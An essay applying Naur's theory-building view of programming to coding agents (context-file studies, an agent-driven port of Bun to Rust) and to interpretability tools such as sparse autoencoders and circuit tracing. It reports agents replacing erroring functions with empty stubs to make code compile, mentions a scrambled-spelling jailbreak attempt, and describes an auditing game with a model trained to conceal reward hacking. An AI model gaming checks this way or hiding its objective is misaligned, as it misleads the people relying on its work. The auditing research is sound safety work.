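Adam Burke's *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* leaves the whole theory to the programmer, but Burke is less strict in practice. He designed notlob, a programming language in which prose and code share a file, partly so that names and explanations can help hold a theory. He also kept two chat sessions as critics of the language, to help hold the language's theory separately from the details of any one program.

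Goedecke argues in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building* that agents do build theories. Their logs are full of guesses about how a system works and attempts to confirm or refute them. When he races agents to find a fault, they sometimes win, and he doubts that anyone could debug a million lines of code without a theory. He thinks the problem is that agents have to rebuild their theory every time. He expects the next big improvement to come from agents that keep what they learn, either in their weights or in sessions that last for weeks.

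In *Knowledge as Code*, Martin Monperrus proposes addressing the same weakness by keeping the theory mainly in the code, where anyone can inspect and run it. This contradicts Naur less directly than it seems to, because Monperrus uses "knowledge" in Popper's sense, for claims that exist whether or not anybody knows them, while Naur was writing about what a person can do. A program could contain a lot of knowledge in Popper's sense and still leave its reader unable to extend it well.

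A few months earlier, Monperrus (2026) had argued in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* that the lasting knowledge is in the specification instead. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote a new coding agent from a 926-word specification, and the new agent then correctly implemented the same specification from scratch. He concluded that people can regenerate an implementation at any time. This resembles Naur's advice to discard a dead program's text and solve the problem afresh, which agents make much easier to follow. But regeneration preserves only what the specification contains. If the library's rule about fines at Christmas exists only in the old code, the new program will lack it.

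Dominic Fox takes a middle position in *Holding A Theory*, an essay on his blog codepoetics. He thinks a theory is spread across people, organisations, documents and running systems, so people can learn part of it from the program. He writes that language models are very good at following the traces of a theory in code but, like group B, often fail to identify which traces matter for the task. He proposes arranging programs and documents so that newcomers can learn from them where extensions belong.

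### What agents can do

Arguments about whether a machine really understands anything are rarely settled, but Naur's definition lets us avoid them, because we can judge a theory in Ryle's sense by what its holder can do and explain. Goedecke also takes this approach, and doesn't mind whether an agent's theory is real or a synthetic equivalent if the agent tests hypotheses and answers questions about a system correctly. So we can ask how well agents do at each of Naur's three abilities.

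Agents can relate a program to the world to some extent. Monperrus describes one that had to automate a messaging application. It ran a short program to create a channel, read the reply, and wrote code to extract the new channel's identifier from replies of that form. In his own agents' sessions, at least 11.6 percent of edits to saved code contained a name or number that first appeared in the output of something the agent had run. When he reran a sample of these earlier checks, the old answer still held in 78 of the 109 cases where the rerun was conclusive.

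But agents discover only the facts they look for. One of Burke's projects used the positions of the stars to recalculate the date of a poem attributed to Sappho. The agent noticed almost at once that two pieces of his sample code were inconsistent, but it missed mistakes that it could have found only by checking the text against outside facts. It did not question an assumption in his specification about the direction of a mountain from Mytilene, and it copied his misspelling of the town's name.

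An agent's ability to explain why a part of a program is as it is seems harder to assess, because the agent can offer a plausible reason for almost any code, and that reason may not be the one the designers had. Monperrus concedes that the reasons behind a choice cannot be executed, so code can carry them only in comments, names and documentation. Tests don't fail when a comment is wrong. For this ability, his proposal therefore amounts to keeping good documentation next to the code. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) agrees with Naur that source code doesn't capture why a program is structured as it is.

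The evidence on responding well to a request for change is mixed, and most of it is anecdotal. Goedecke says about 80 percent of what his agents produce does not fit his picture of the system, and he either stops them or tells them what they have missed. About half of the rest ends up in the program. He is doing what group A did for group B, and the large share he rejects suggests the agents' theories are much worse than his. But these are one programmer's quick judgements, made using models that AI companies have since replaced.

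Burke saw agents make the kind of change that Naur called a patch. His language had a grammar file that was supposed to define its keywords, but the agent handled many of them in separate Python code until he had it move them back. In another project, the agent wrote workarounds when it could have used an existing set of data definitions. He had to intervene each time, and he remarks that senior developers will recognise the pattern from human teams. But his two critics found places where the prose and the code no longer matched. The one he had asked to write in the style of Hunter S. Thompson found more bugs than the other.

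*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) uses linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to read a property from a network's internal activity. From an agent's activity while it edited a program, the probes could recover properties of the current version, such as whether it was correct, and properties of versions the agent had not yet written. This supports Goedecke's claim that agents build a local picture of the code, but it doesn't show that the picture includes what the designers meant by a branch, or that the network uses the properties the probes recover.

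### Does written context help?

If agents lose their theories between sessions, developers can write down what the agents need. They do this in context files, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent's software adds to the model's input. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes these files as an agent's long-term memory. They contain such things as the project's architecture, coding conventions and test commands. More than 60,000 open-source repositories have one.

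Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether the files work. They gave four agents 300 tasks from 11 popular Python projects that had no context files, and 138 tasks from 12 less-known projects whose developers had written them. The agents worked without a file, with a file that the agent had generated from the repository, or with the developers' own file. A change succeeded if it passed all the tests. These are the average results compared with having no file:

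| Context file | Projects | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | Popular | −0.5% (*p* = 0.87) | +20% |
| Machine-written | Less-known | −2% (*p* = 0.37) | +23% |
| Developer-written | Less-known | +2.4% (*p* = 0.21) | +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the machine-written ones (*p* = 0.038), perhaps because a machine-written file contains only what an agent has already found in the repository. Stronger models did not consistently write better files.

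The agents acted on the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains most of the extra cost. The repository overviews failed, however. Eight of the 12 developer-written files included one, yet agents with context files did not reach the relevant code in meaningfully fewer steps.

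The result gives Naur only limited support. The agents had the documents and were no better off, but the experiment tested a narrow kind of document. The files mostly contained overviews and instructions about tools, much of which an agent can work out from the repository, and did not systematically record why the program was as it was. For the less-known projects, the researchers also had an AI rewrite each task as a precise specification, using the original developers' solution as a guide. Fair testing required this, but it did some of the work of relating a new demand to the program before the agent started. The tests also checked only behaviour, so a change like entering the school as a borrower would have passed.

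Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, repeated the comparison with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on a much smaller set of tasks from three projects. Each agent attempted each task three times without context, three times with the whole context file, and three times with a set of topic pages that it could consult:

| Agent | No context | Whole file | Topic pages |
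|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 15 tasks | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex, 17 tasks | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

These differences could easily be chance, but the study could also have missed large effects. By Khatri's own estimate, it had only a 57 percent chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points, and detecting a difference of 10 points would require between 120 and 200 tasks.

Khatri also examined attempts that failed only a few tests, and concluded that the agents lacked skill rather than knowledge of the project. In one case this seems right, because the agent built the whole feature but made a mistake in it. In another, the program was supposed to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent's code renewed it only after a request had failed. Khatri counts this as a poor choice of pattern, though Naur might have seen it as missing theory, since knowing which pattern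 suits a program is part of knowing the program.

A single sentence did seem to help in one project, where the context file warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the warning and 2.44 times with it. It also finished about a quarter sooner with the warning. Khatri found this only by looking through the results afterwards, and there were just five tasks, but we would expect this result if context files work best for relational knowledge, which is missing only because nobody thought to mention it. An earlier study by Lulla and colleagues, which Khatri summarises, also found that agents finished faster with context files. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a practical guide, lists both Gloaguen's and Khatri's experiments under null or conflicting results and advises teams to measure whether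 their own files help.

Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since these experiments, so the success rates are out of date. The effect of context files may have changed too. A stronger agent can find more in the repository for itself, which makes an overview even less useful, but it may also make better use of the reasons a context file records. Neither experiment followed a program through a long series of changes, which is when Naur expected the damage to appear.

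### Porting Bun

The most impressive recent work by agents on an existing program is the translation of Bun, which runs JavaScript code, installs packages and runs tests. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he had agents translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to another, Rust, in 11 days in May 2026. He created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, and he used an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, so he has an interest in the result. Willison (2026) confirmed independently that the Rust version is in use, by finding the names of 563 of its source files in his copy of Claude Code.

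Memory faults had been a problem in Bun. A Zig programmer has to make sure that the program frees each piece of memory exactly once, while Rust does much of this automatically and its compiler rejects many memory mistakes. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's usual Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. Agents then worked out how long the program needed each field of every data structure and recorded their answers in a table, which Sumner read. After a trial on three files, they translated all 1,448, with up to 64 agents working at once. For each agent that wrote code, two others checked it for faults, seeing only the change and not the writer's reasoning.

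Sumner watched the work for most of the 11 days and changed the agents' instructions when something went wrong. For instance, when he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty ones. They also began writing long comments to justify their workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it.

The main check was Bun's existing test suite. Its tests run small programs or commands and compare the results with what Bun's developers expect. They are written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on both versions. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million comparisons. Sumner accepted the new version once it had passed every test on all six platforms, with no tests deleted or skipped.

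The tests still missed 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. Zig's `assert` always runs the expression it checks, but Rust's `debug_assert!` leaves it out of the released program. One such expression also added a file to a list, so the released version never added the file. For another fault, an agent wrote 64 as a placeholder where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects needed more.

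Sumner thinks the work would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. The agents' work up to the merge cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. This makes part of Spolsky's case against rewriting outdated, because that part relied on how long a company must wait for the new version. It doesn't answer his point about accumulated fixes, because Sumner kept those by having the agents translate the old code closely rather than start over.

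The port does not test revival, because Bun was never dead in Naur's sense. Its creator supervised the work, his team was still there, and he chose a close translation partly so that they could keep maintaining the program. He says that anyone who understood the Zig code will understand the Rust code. The team's theory therefore survived, because the port kept the structure it described. No one asked for a change in Bun's purpose either, and the old program's behaviour settled nearly every question about what the new one should do, as it did in the reconstruction of *Super Mario 64*.

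The port came closer to revival when the agents worked out how long each piece of memory had to last. Much of this was not explicit in the Zig code, but they reconstructed it well enough for the new version to work. However, they could recover it by tracing the code, because it concerns what the program does, and they did not have to find out why anyone had wanted the program to do it.

### What would test revival

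A government agency that wanted to translate a 50-year-old tax program would have a harder task than Sumner, and would probably not have a test suite like Bun's. Coding agents could write tests from the old program's behaviour, but passing them would show only that the translation was faithful. To revive the program, the agents or the people working with them would also have to add a new tax law to it without help from its authors, and someone independent would have to judge whether the change fitted.

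Naur's claims about revival are also easier to test with agents than with people, because a team of programmers can't forget a program and relearn it under different conditions, while every new agent session starts without the last one's theory. Researchers could choose a private program that isn't in the agent's training data and whose designers are still available, then request the same changes in many separate sessions. Some sessions would get only the code, others would also get a full record of the designers' reasons, and others could question the designers. The designers would then judge whether each change worked and fitted the design, without knowing which session had produced it. If the written record helped as much as the designers' answers, Naur's claim that newcomers need contact with them would look doubtful, at least for agents. If only the answers helped, the researchers could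 add them to the record and see whether new sessions did better on the next request.

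## What do feature catalogs and circuit diagrams record, and what do they leave out?

Nobody could run that experiment on a trained neural network, because it has no designers who could explain its inner workings or judge whether a change fits them. Feature catalogs record what parts of a network respond to, and circuit diagrams record how some of those parts affect one another on particular inputs. Both leave out much of the computation, and two catalogs of the same network can differ widely.

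### How researchers make a catalog

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a series of layers. Between layers, the network's activity at a token is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Many of these numbers each respond to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept a direction, which is a particular mixture of the numbers.

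A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to find these directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe how it rewrites the list of numbers *x* as a sum:

*x* ≈ *x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ + *b*

Each *d* is a learned direction, or feature. The *z* in front of it is zero or positive and gives the feature's activity at this token, and *b* is a constant. There are usually many times more features than numbers in *x*, so the same *x* can be written in many ways. Training chooses among them by making this quantity as small as possible on average:

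‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

The first part is the reconstruction error, which grows as the sum differs more from the original activity. The second is a penalty on active features, weighted by λ. Suppose *x* is (3, 4). Two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can reproduce *x* with activities of 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ. One feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) can also reproduce *x*, with an activity of 5 and a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favours descriptions in which few features are active at once. Some versions drop the penalty and allow only a fixed number of active features.

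Training produces features without names. To name them, researchers run a large amount of text through the network and collect passages where a given feature is active. A person or another language model then reads the passages and writes a label, such as "Texas". Researchers usually score an automatic label by testing whether it predicts when the feature will be active in new passages, according to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026). In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested each label on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that did not, and the labels scored 0.72 out of 1 on average.

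A label can predict a feature's activity fairly well and still be wrong about what the feature does. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) checked this for addition by running every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 through a network. They found numerous mistakes in the labels they had given features based on ordinary text. For example, a feature they had thought was for any sum ending in 5 was actually for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Most concepts have no complete list of cases to test, so similar mistakes would be harder to find.

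### From features to a circuit diagram

A catalog lists a network's parts but doesn't explain how they work together. To study how they interact, Ameisen and colleagues used a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's output from that same output, while a transcoder predicts it from the layer's input (*DifFRACT*, 2026). The transcoder's features can therefore stand in for the layer, and researchers can calculate how a feature before the layer affects one after it.

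Transcoders replace only the layers that process each token separately, not the attention layers, which move information between tokens. For a chosen prompt, the researchers keep the original network's attention patterns fixed and add error terms to make up for whatever the transcoder failed to predict. The resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original network, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for that prompt, because the error terms differ for every input.

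The researchers can now calculate the influence of one feature, *s*, on a later one, *t*:

*A* = *a* × *w*

Here *a* is the activity of *s* on this prompt, and *w* is the strength of the connection from *s* to *t*. If *s* has an activity of 4 and the connection has a strength of 0.5, *s* adds 2 to *t*'s input. An attribution graph shows the tokens, active features, error terms and possible outputs as points, and these influences as arrows between them.

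Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the points and arrows that have little influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues show what this costs for one prompt, which asks for an acronym:

| Pruning threshold | Points left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important points comes from features still in the graph. When the researchers cut the graph to 55 points, a person can study it in an afternoon, but about 30 percent of that input comes from error terms or from the removed points.

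### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used a transcoder with 30 million features to apply this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person would probably go from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The researchers wanted to know whether the model also took an intermediate step or had memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training text.

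The researchers used their judgement to choose a prompt with an obvious intermediate step to look for, and they published the example because the analysis succeeded. They say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call the published cases a biased sample.

Lindsey and colleagues also had to decide how heavily to prune the graph and what to name the remaining features. One feature they grouped under "Texas" responds to text about Texas law and government. The legal part hardly matters when the question is about a capital, but it might matter a lot on another prompt. They describe their short labels as very rough interpretations.

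Finally, they sorted the features by hand into groups with related meanings, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The paper's simplified diagram shows these groups instead of single features. Ameisen and colleagues had tried to automate the grouping but found no automatic method that covered all the groupings they needed. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to a model that also takes images, human experts still derive the final circuit from the graph.

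In the finished diagram, the Dallas features activate the Texas features. The Texas features and the features for a capital together activate features that make the model output "Austin". Dallas also connects directly to Austin, so the model has a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

The diagram describes the substitute model, so the researchers fixed their labels and groups and then tested the diagram by intervening in the original network. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, but the features for saying a capital hardly changed. The network then named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, its completions were not capitals.

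For the most telling test, the researchers made a second graph for the same question about Oakland, in which California features replaced the Texas ones. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas group and activated the California group, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas group works as its label describes on this prompt, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain why the model named California's capital.

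The tests confirm which way the influence runs, but they are weaker evidence of how strong it normally is. The researchers chose how strongly to suppress or activate each group of features, and Ameisen and colleagues say that they typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. Some of the changes had to be stronger when the substituted features did not represent a US state.

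The researchers' expectations did not determine every result, though. When they studied how the model completes a rhyming couplet, they expected it to find a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the line began, and suppressing them changed how the line ended.

### How much do the graphs miss?

The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7 percent. Ameisen and colleagues got the error down to about 11.5 percent for a smaller 18-layer model. These figures don't directly measure how much of the model's behaviour the transcoder captures, because a small error in an important place can change the answer. When the researchers ran the 18-layer model with transcoder features and no error terms, its most likely next token matched the original's on only half of a varied set of prompts. The test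 was fairly hard, because they had left out prompts where the original was wrong or very confident.

The errors can also cluster on the prompts that matter most. In one attempted jailbreak, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the points in the graph for the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request.

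Another gap comes from holding attention fixed. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature active on the text after the correct option. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that depended on where attention moved information from.

A later post by the same team on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, adds attention to the graphs. The researchers call this a significant improvement, and it let them confirm some explanations they could only suggest before. They say many questions about attention remain open. Others can use a similar method on models whose weights are public. Anthropic released tools for drawing the original kind of graph in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*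 (2025). Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced a version with attention in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. It is on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features.

Better transcoders have brought smaller gains. Researchers measure these partly with a replacement score, the share of the influence on an output that they can trace to the prompt rather than to error terms. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a transcoder whose layers share a single budget of active features. On 100 prompts, sharing the budget instead of giving each layer its own raised the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617 and the completeness score from 0.894 to 0.902. With the shared budget, about 38 percent of the influence still came from error terms.

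A graph with no error terms could still be wrong about the mechanism, because a transcoder can predict a layer's output without computing it the same way. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same changes in the original and the substitute model. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. The method is therefore more reliable for a single arrow than for a long chain of them.

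### Would a second catalog list the same features?

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers, so Paulo and Belrose asked whether a different random start would produce the same features. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same network with the same text in the same order, then matched each feature in one with its closest counterpart in the other. They counted two features as shared if both the directions that detect them and the directions that write them back were similar enough. The two autoencoders shared 42 percent of their features for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30 percent for the larger Llama 3 8B.

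Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in a typical catalog appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features had labels with high scores, so they were not just noise. One run found a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest feature in another run responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a catalog is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a network's activity, not a complete list of the features the network really uses.

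This resembles Moor's point that a program's instructions can be grouped in different ways. A programmer can say which grouping the designers had in mind, but a trained network has no such intended grouping.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement between runs. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early, fairly small language model, and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. The average was about 75 percent, with most features reappearing in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The figure is probably higher partly because the catalog was smaller, since Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement between smaller catalogs. Gerasimov and colleagues also compared only the directions that write features back, which is a looser test.

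Removing the unstable features damaged the reconstruction and the network's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. The labels for unstable features also tended to describe superficial things. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of them, compared with 11.3 percent of the labels for stable features.

Unstable features from different runs also lay in much the same region of the network's activity, even though their individual directions differed. Similarly, two surveyors can locate every point in a field using different directions, one measuring north and east and the other measuring along and across a road that runs at an angle. If networks work this way, a catalog can identify a region correctly but divide it into features arbitrarily. That matters to someone who relies on the labels, since each label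 belongs to a single feature.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built new autoencoders from features that had reappeared in many runs. These were more stable, and after brief further training they reconstructed the network's activity almost as well as ordinary ones. This is a practical improvement, though it requires several training runs instead of one.

Reconstruction error alone reveals little about whether an autoencoder trained on less text has found the same features as one trained on more. Ghosh and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens. With only 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to that of the full version, but in one setup just 2 percent of the features strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, 29 percent did. Training on activity selected for variety often improved the scores of automatic labels but made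 reconstruction worse, so a more readable catalog is not always more faithful.

Korznikov and colleagues cast further doubt on the usual tests. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed part of the machinery at random values, or kept the features' directions close to random starting points. The partly random versions did nearly as well:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
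|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Scores of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a given concept in a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This shows that a catalog can pass these tests without capturing the network's own features. It doesn't show that trained features are meaningless, because the autoencoders still had plenty of room to adapt. In one of these versions, a feature's direction could move by up to about 37 degrees from its random start, and the other parts could learn freely.

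The same researchers also made artificial data from 3,200 features they had chosen, so they knew which ones an autoencoder should find. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. All four reconstructed the data about equally well. They found mainly the most common features, so several catalogs of a real network could agree with one another and all miss the same rare ones.

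### What could a newcomer learn from these records?

An engineer might join a company after its interpretability researchers have left, and find their catalog and graphs. She would be in a similar position to the programmers who inherited group A's compiler, except that the researchers hadn't designed the model they described, so their theory was an outsider's from the start. If they mislabelled a feature, no designer could spot the mistake at a glance as group A did, and she could find it only by further experiments. But no older and better theory would have been lost, and her own may turn out to be better than theirs.

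The catalog would give her part of Naur's first ability, relating the program to the world, because it lists which features respond to text about Texas or about capitals. But a programmer who has the theory of a program can also say what the program does not deal with, and that is hard to learn from a catalog. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may not have planned the rhymes in the other poems, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words.

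She would find it harder to explain why the parts are as they are. Nobody chose the Texas features or rejected an alternative to them, so there is no rationale to recover, but there can still be another kind of explanation. In addition problems, Ameisen and colleagues found features for particular pairs of final digits, such as 6 and 9. These features come between those for the two numbers and those for the sum, and the researchers were able to show why the network needs this intermediate step.

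A feature becomes active when its total input is high enough, and in one step that input can only be an amount for the first number plus an amount for the second. A feature for "the sum is 5" has to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The combined input for these two problems equals the combined input for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four amounts are added in both cases. The feature must therefore also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, even though their sums are 4 and 6, so a network can't recognise a sum in a single step of this kind.

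This is a real justification, and anyone can learn it by reading. But it depends on the network's design, which people chose, and it works because arithmetic is so regular. Explanations usually stop before reaching a justification. For example, when a user supplied a wrong answer as a hint to a hard maths problem, the graph showed the model working backwards from the hint to a step that would lead to it, but not why the model used the hint at all.

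The record helps least with Naur's third ability, responding well to a request for change. The engineer can use the Dallas experiment to predict the effect of swapping one group of features on one prompt. Suppose that Texas moved its capital to Houston and she had to update the model. She could start with the features that the graph shows pushing the model towards "Austin". But the graph would not show which other answers depend on those features, such as answers about Austin's music, or which other routes lead to "Austin" when someone words the question differently. She would also have to change the weights, whereas the intervention in the experiment lasted for a single run.

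The routes also varied in another model that Lindsey and colleagues studied, which other researchers had trained to give answers that a flawed rating system would score highly. That system supposedly gave higher scores to poems with an extra verse about the poem itself, and to recipes with chocolate. Suppressing the features for these flaws cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48 to 12 percent. The same features contributed when the model recommended chocolate for soup, but features that are active in recipes generally contributed more. An engineer who had seen only the graph for the poem would not have known about this second route.

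The engineer would need a description of the connections that holds for all prompts. Ameisen and colleagues can calculate one for their transcoders, but have found it hard to understand, partly because it includes strong connections that have no effect, since the features they link are never active together. They made sense of it mainly for narrow tasks such as addition. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary finding that a feature's connections to later features predict whether changing that feature will steer the model's behaviour. This could help the engineer choose which features to adjust.

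She could not tell from it whether her change fitted the network or was a patch. Group A could judge this for group B's changes because it knew what the compiler's structure was for. Nobody has yet worked out what would make one correct change to a trained network fit better than another, so she would have to test the model on as many other questions as she could and see which answers had changed.

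## Can people who did not make these artifacts use them?

Outsiders, usually language models, can often use the labels in a feature catalog to predict when a feature will be active. There is weaker evidence that a catalog helps them find out what is wrong with a network. Several groups have applied Anthropic's circuit-tracing method to other networks, but most of them also worked with its makers, so their success does not show what they could have learned from the published tools and diagrams alone. In the best-known case where people rebuilt part of a network from a description of it, they had written the description themselves.

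### Predicting when a feature is active

In the least demanding test, a reader gets a feature's label and some new passages, and predicts which passages activate the feature. The reader is usually a language model, because a catalog can have millions of features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) compares several versions of this test. A model wrote each label after seeing 40 short passages in which the feature was active. In detection, a model reads the label and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in a new passage. In fuzzing, the researchers mark some of the words, and the model predicts whether the feature is active on them. In simulation, an older version, the model predicts how strongly the feature responds to every token.

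The researchers compared these scores with human judgement by having people rate how well 81 labels fitted a total of 700 passages. The ratings correlated at 0.69 with the fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. A language model is therefore a usable but imperfect substitute for a human reader. The researchers estimate that a million labels would cost about $200 to write and $5,900 to check by detection, so a catalog can easily contain many untested labels.

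In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) examined whether labels for sparse autoencoder features still work on text from new sources. They trained the autoencoders on models that turn medical questions and documents into lists of numbers, which a search system uses to match questions with documents. They scored each label by whether it predicted if the feature would be active on a given text. They trained the autoencoders on one medical collection and report that the features' interpretations carried over to collections not used in training.

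The labels could also help explain a failed search. One question asked what laboratory monitoring newborn babies need when they take retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A. The system ranked a passage that answered it only 23rd. Features labelled "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance" favoured a passage that mentioned all three but did not answer the question, while "infant health" favoured the right one. A doctor can follow this explanation without knowing how the network works, though she might have guessed much of it by reading the two passages.

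A label can score well and still mislead its readers. Suppose a catalog gives the label "Texas" to a feature that responds only to text about Texas law and government. If the active passages in the test are about Texas courts and the inactive ones are about tennis and cookery, a reader who knows only the label will sort every passage correctly. But she would expect the feature to respond to a guide to Texas barbecue, and it would not. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) looks for this problem by generating new text to fit each label. It reports eight features with label scores above 0.9 that did not respond to any of the new text. For three of them, the problem may have been the new text rather than the label, because the text began with the words meant to activate the feature.

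Two other changes make the test harder to pass by luck. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), some of the passages that don't activate the feature do activate a similar one, so a vague label no longer works. In addition, one language model writes the labels and a different one reads them. In Anthropic's procedure, as *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes it in a critique of the company's claims, the same language model writes the label and then makes predictions from it. A label may work only for the model that wrote it, just as a programmer's notes may make sense only to that programmer.

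Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) trained autoencoders on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the labels for the autoencoders' features scored about as well as those for trained networks. One possible reason is that a random network still passes on information about which word it has received, so a feature can track a single word, which makes it easy to label. A high average score therefore shows that readers can use the labels, but not that the labels describe anything the network learned.

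The test can also make a useful feature look meaningless. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made the network produce words about reputation, but they could not find a simple description of the text that activated it. A reader could learn what this feature does only from its effects. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) includes effects in some of its explanations of features in image networks, using reconstructed images that show what changes when the researchers amplify or suppress a feature. The reader, GPT-5.6-Terra, has to pick which of two images activates the feature more.

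None of these readers needed to speak to the people who made the catalog. But they used only a small part of the first ability Naur describes, relating a program to the world. Someone with a list of the library program's functions might correctly predict which one runs when a borrower returns a book, yet be unable to explain or change it. Even perfect scores would be compatible with all five of Naur's claims.

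### Searching for a hidden objective

Diagnosis is harder than prediction because the investigator doesn't know in advance which features matter. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested diagnosis with an auditing game. They trained a model to pursue and conceal a form of reward hacking, which means getting high ratings without doing what the raters wanted. Teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

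That result alone does not show how much a feature catalog helped, and the same people cannot play again without it because they now know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, avoided this problem by having AI agents play the game many times. The agents could talk to the model, search its training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective 13 percent of the time, and agents tended to fix on an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents at once and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent.

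The researchers concluded that the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were both key to winning. In one investigation, an agent used the interpretability tools to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it with further checks. The tools helped the agent decide where to look, which is useful when a model could be misbehaving in thousands of ways. But this does not show that a catalog would be enough by itself. An investigator who can search the training data may find a direct description of what the model learned, as a maintainer may find the reason for a design in an old email. Companies rarely give outsiders that access, so a catalog could matter more to an outside investigator than it did in this game.

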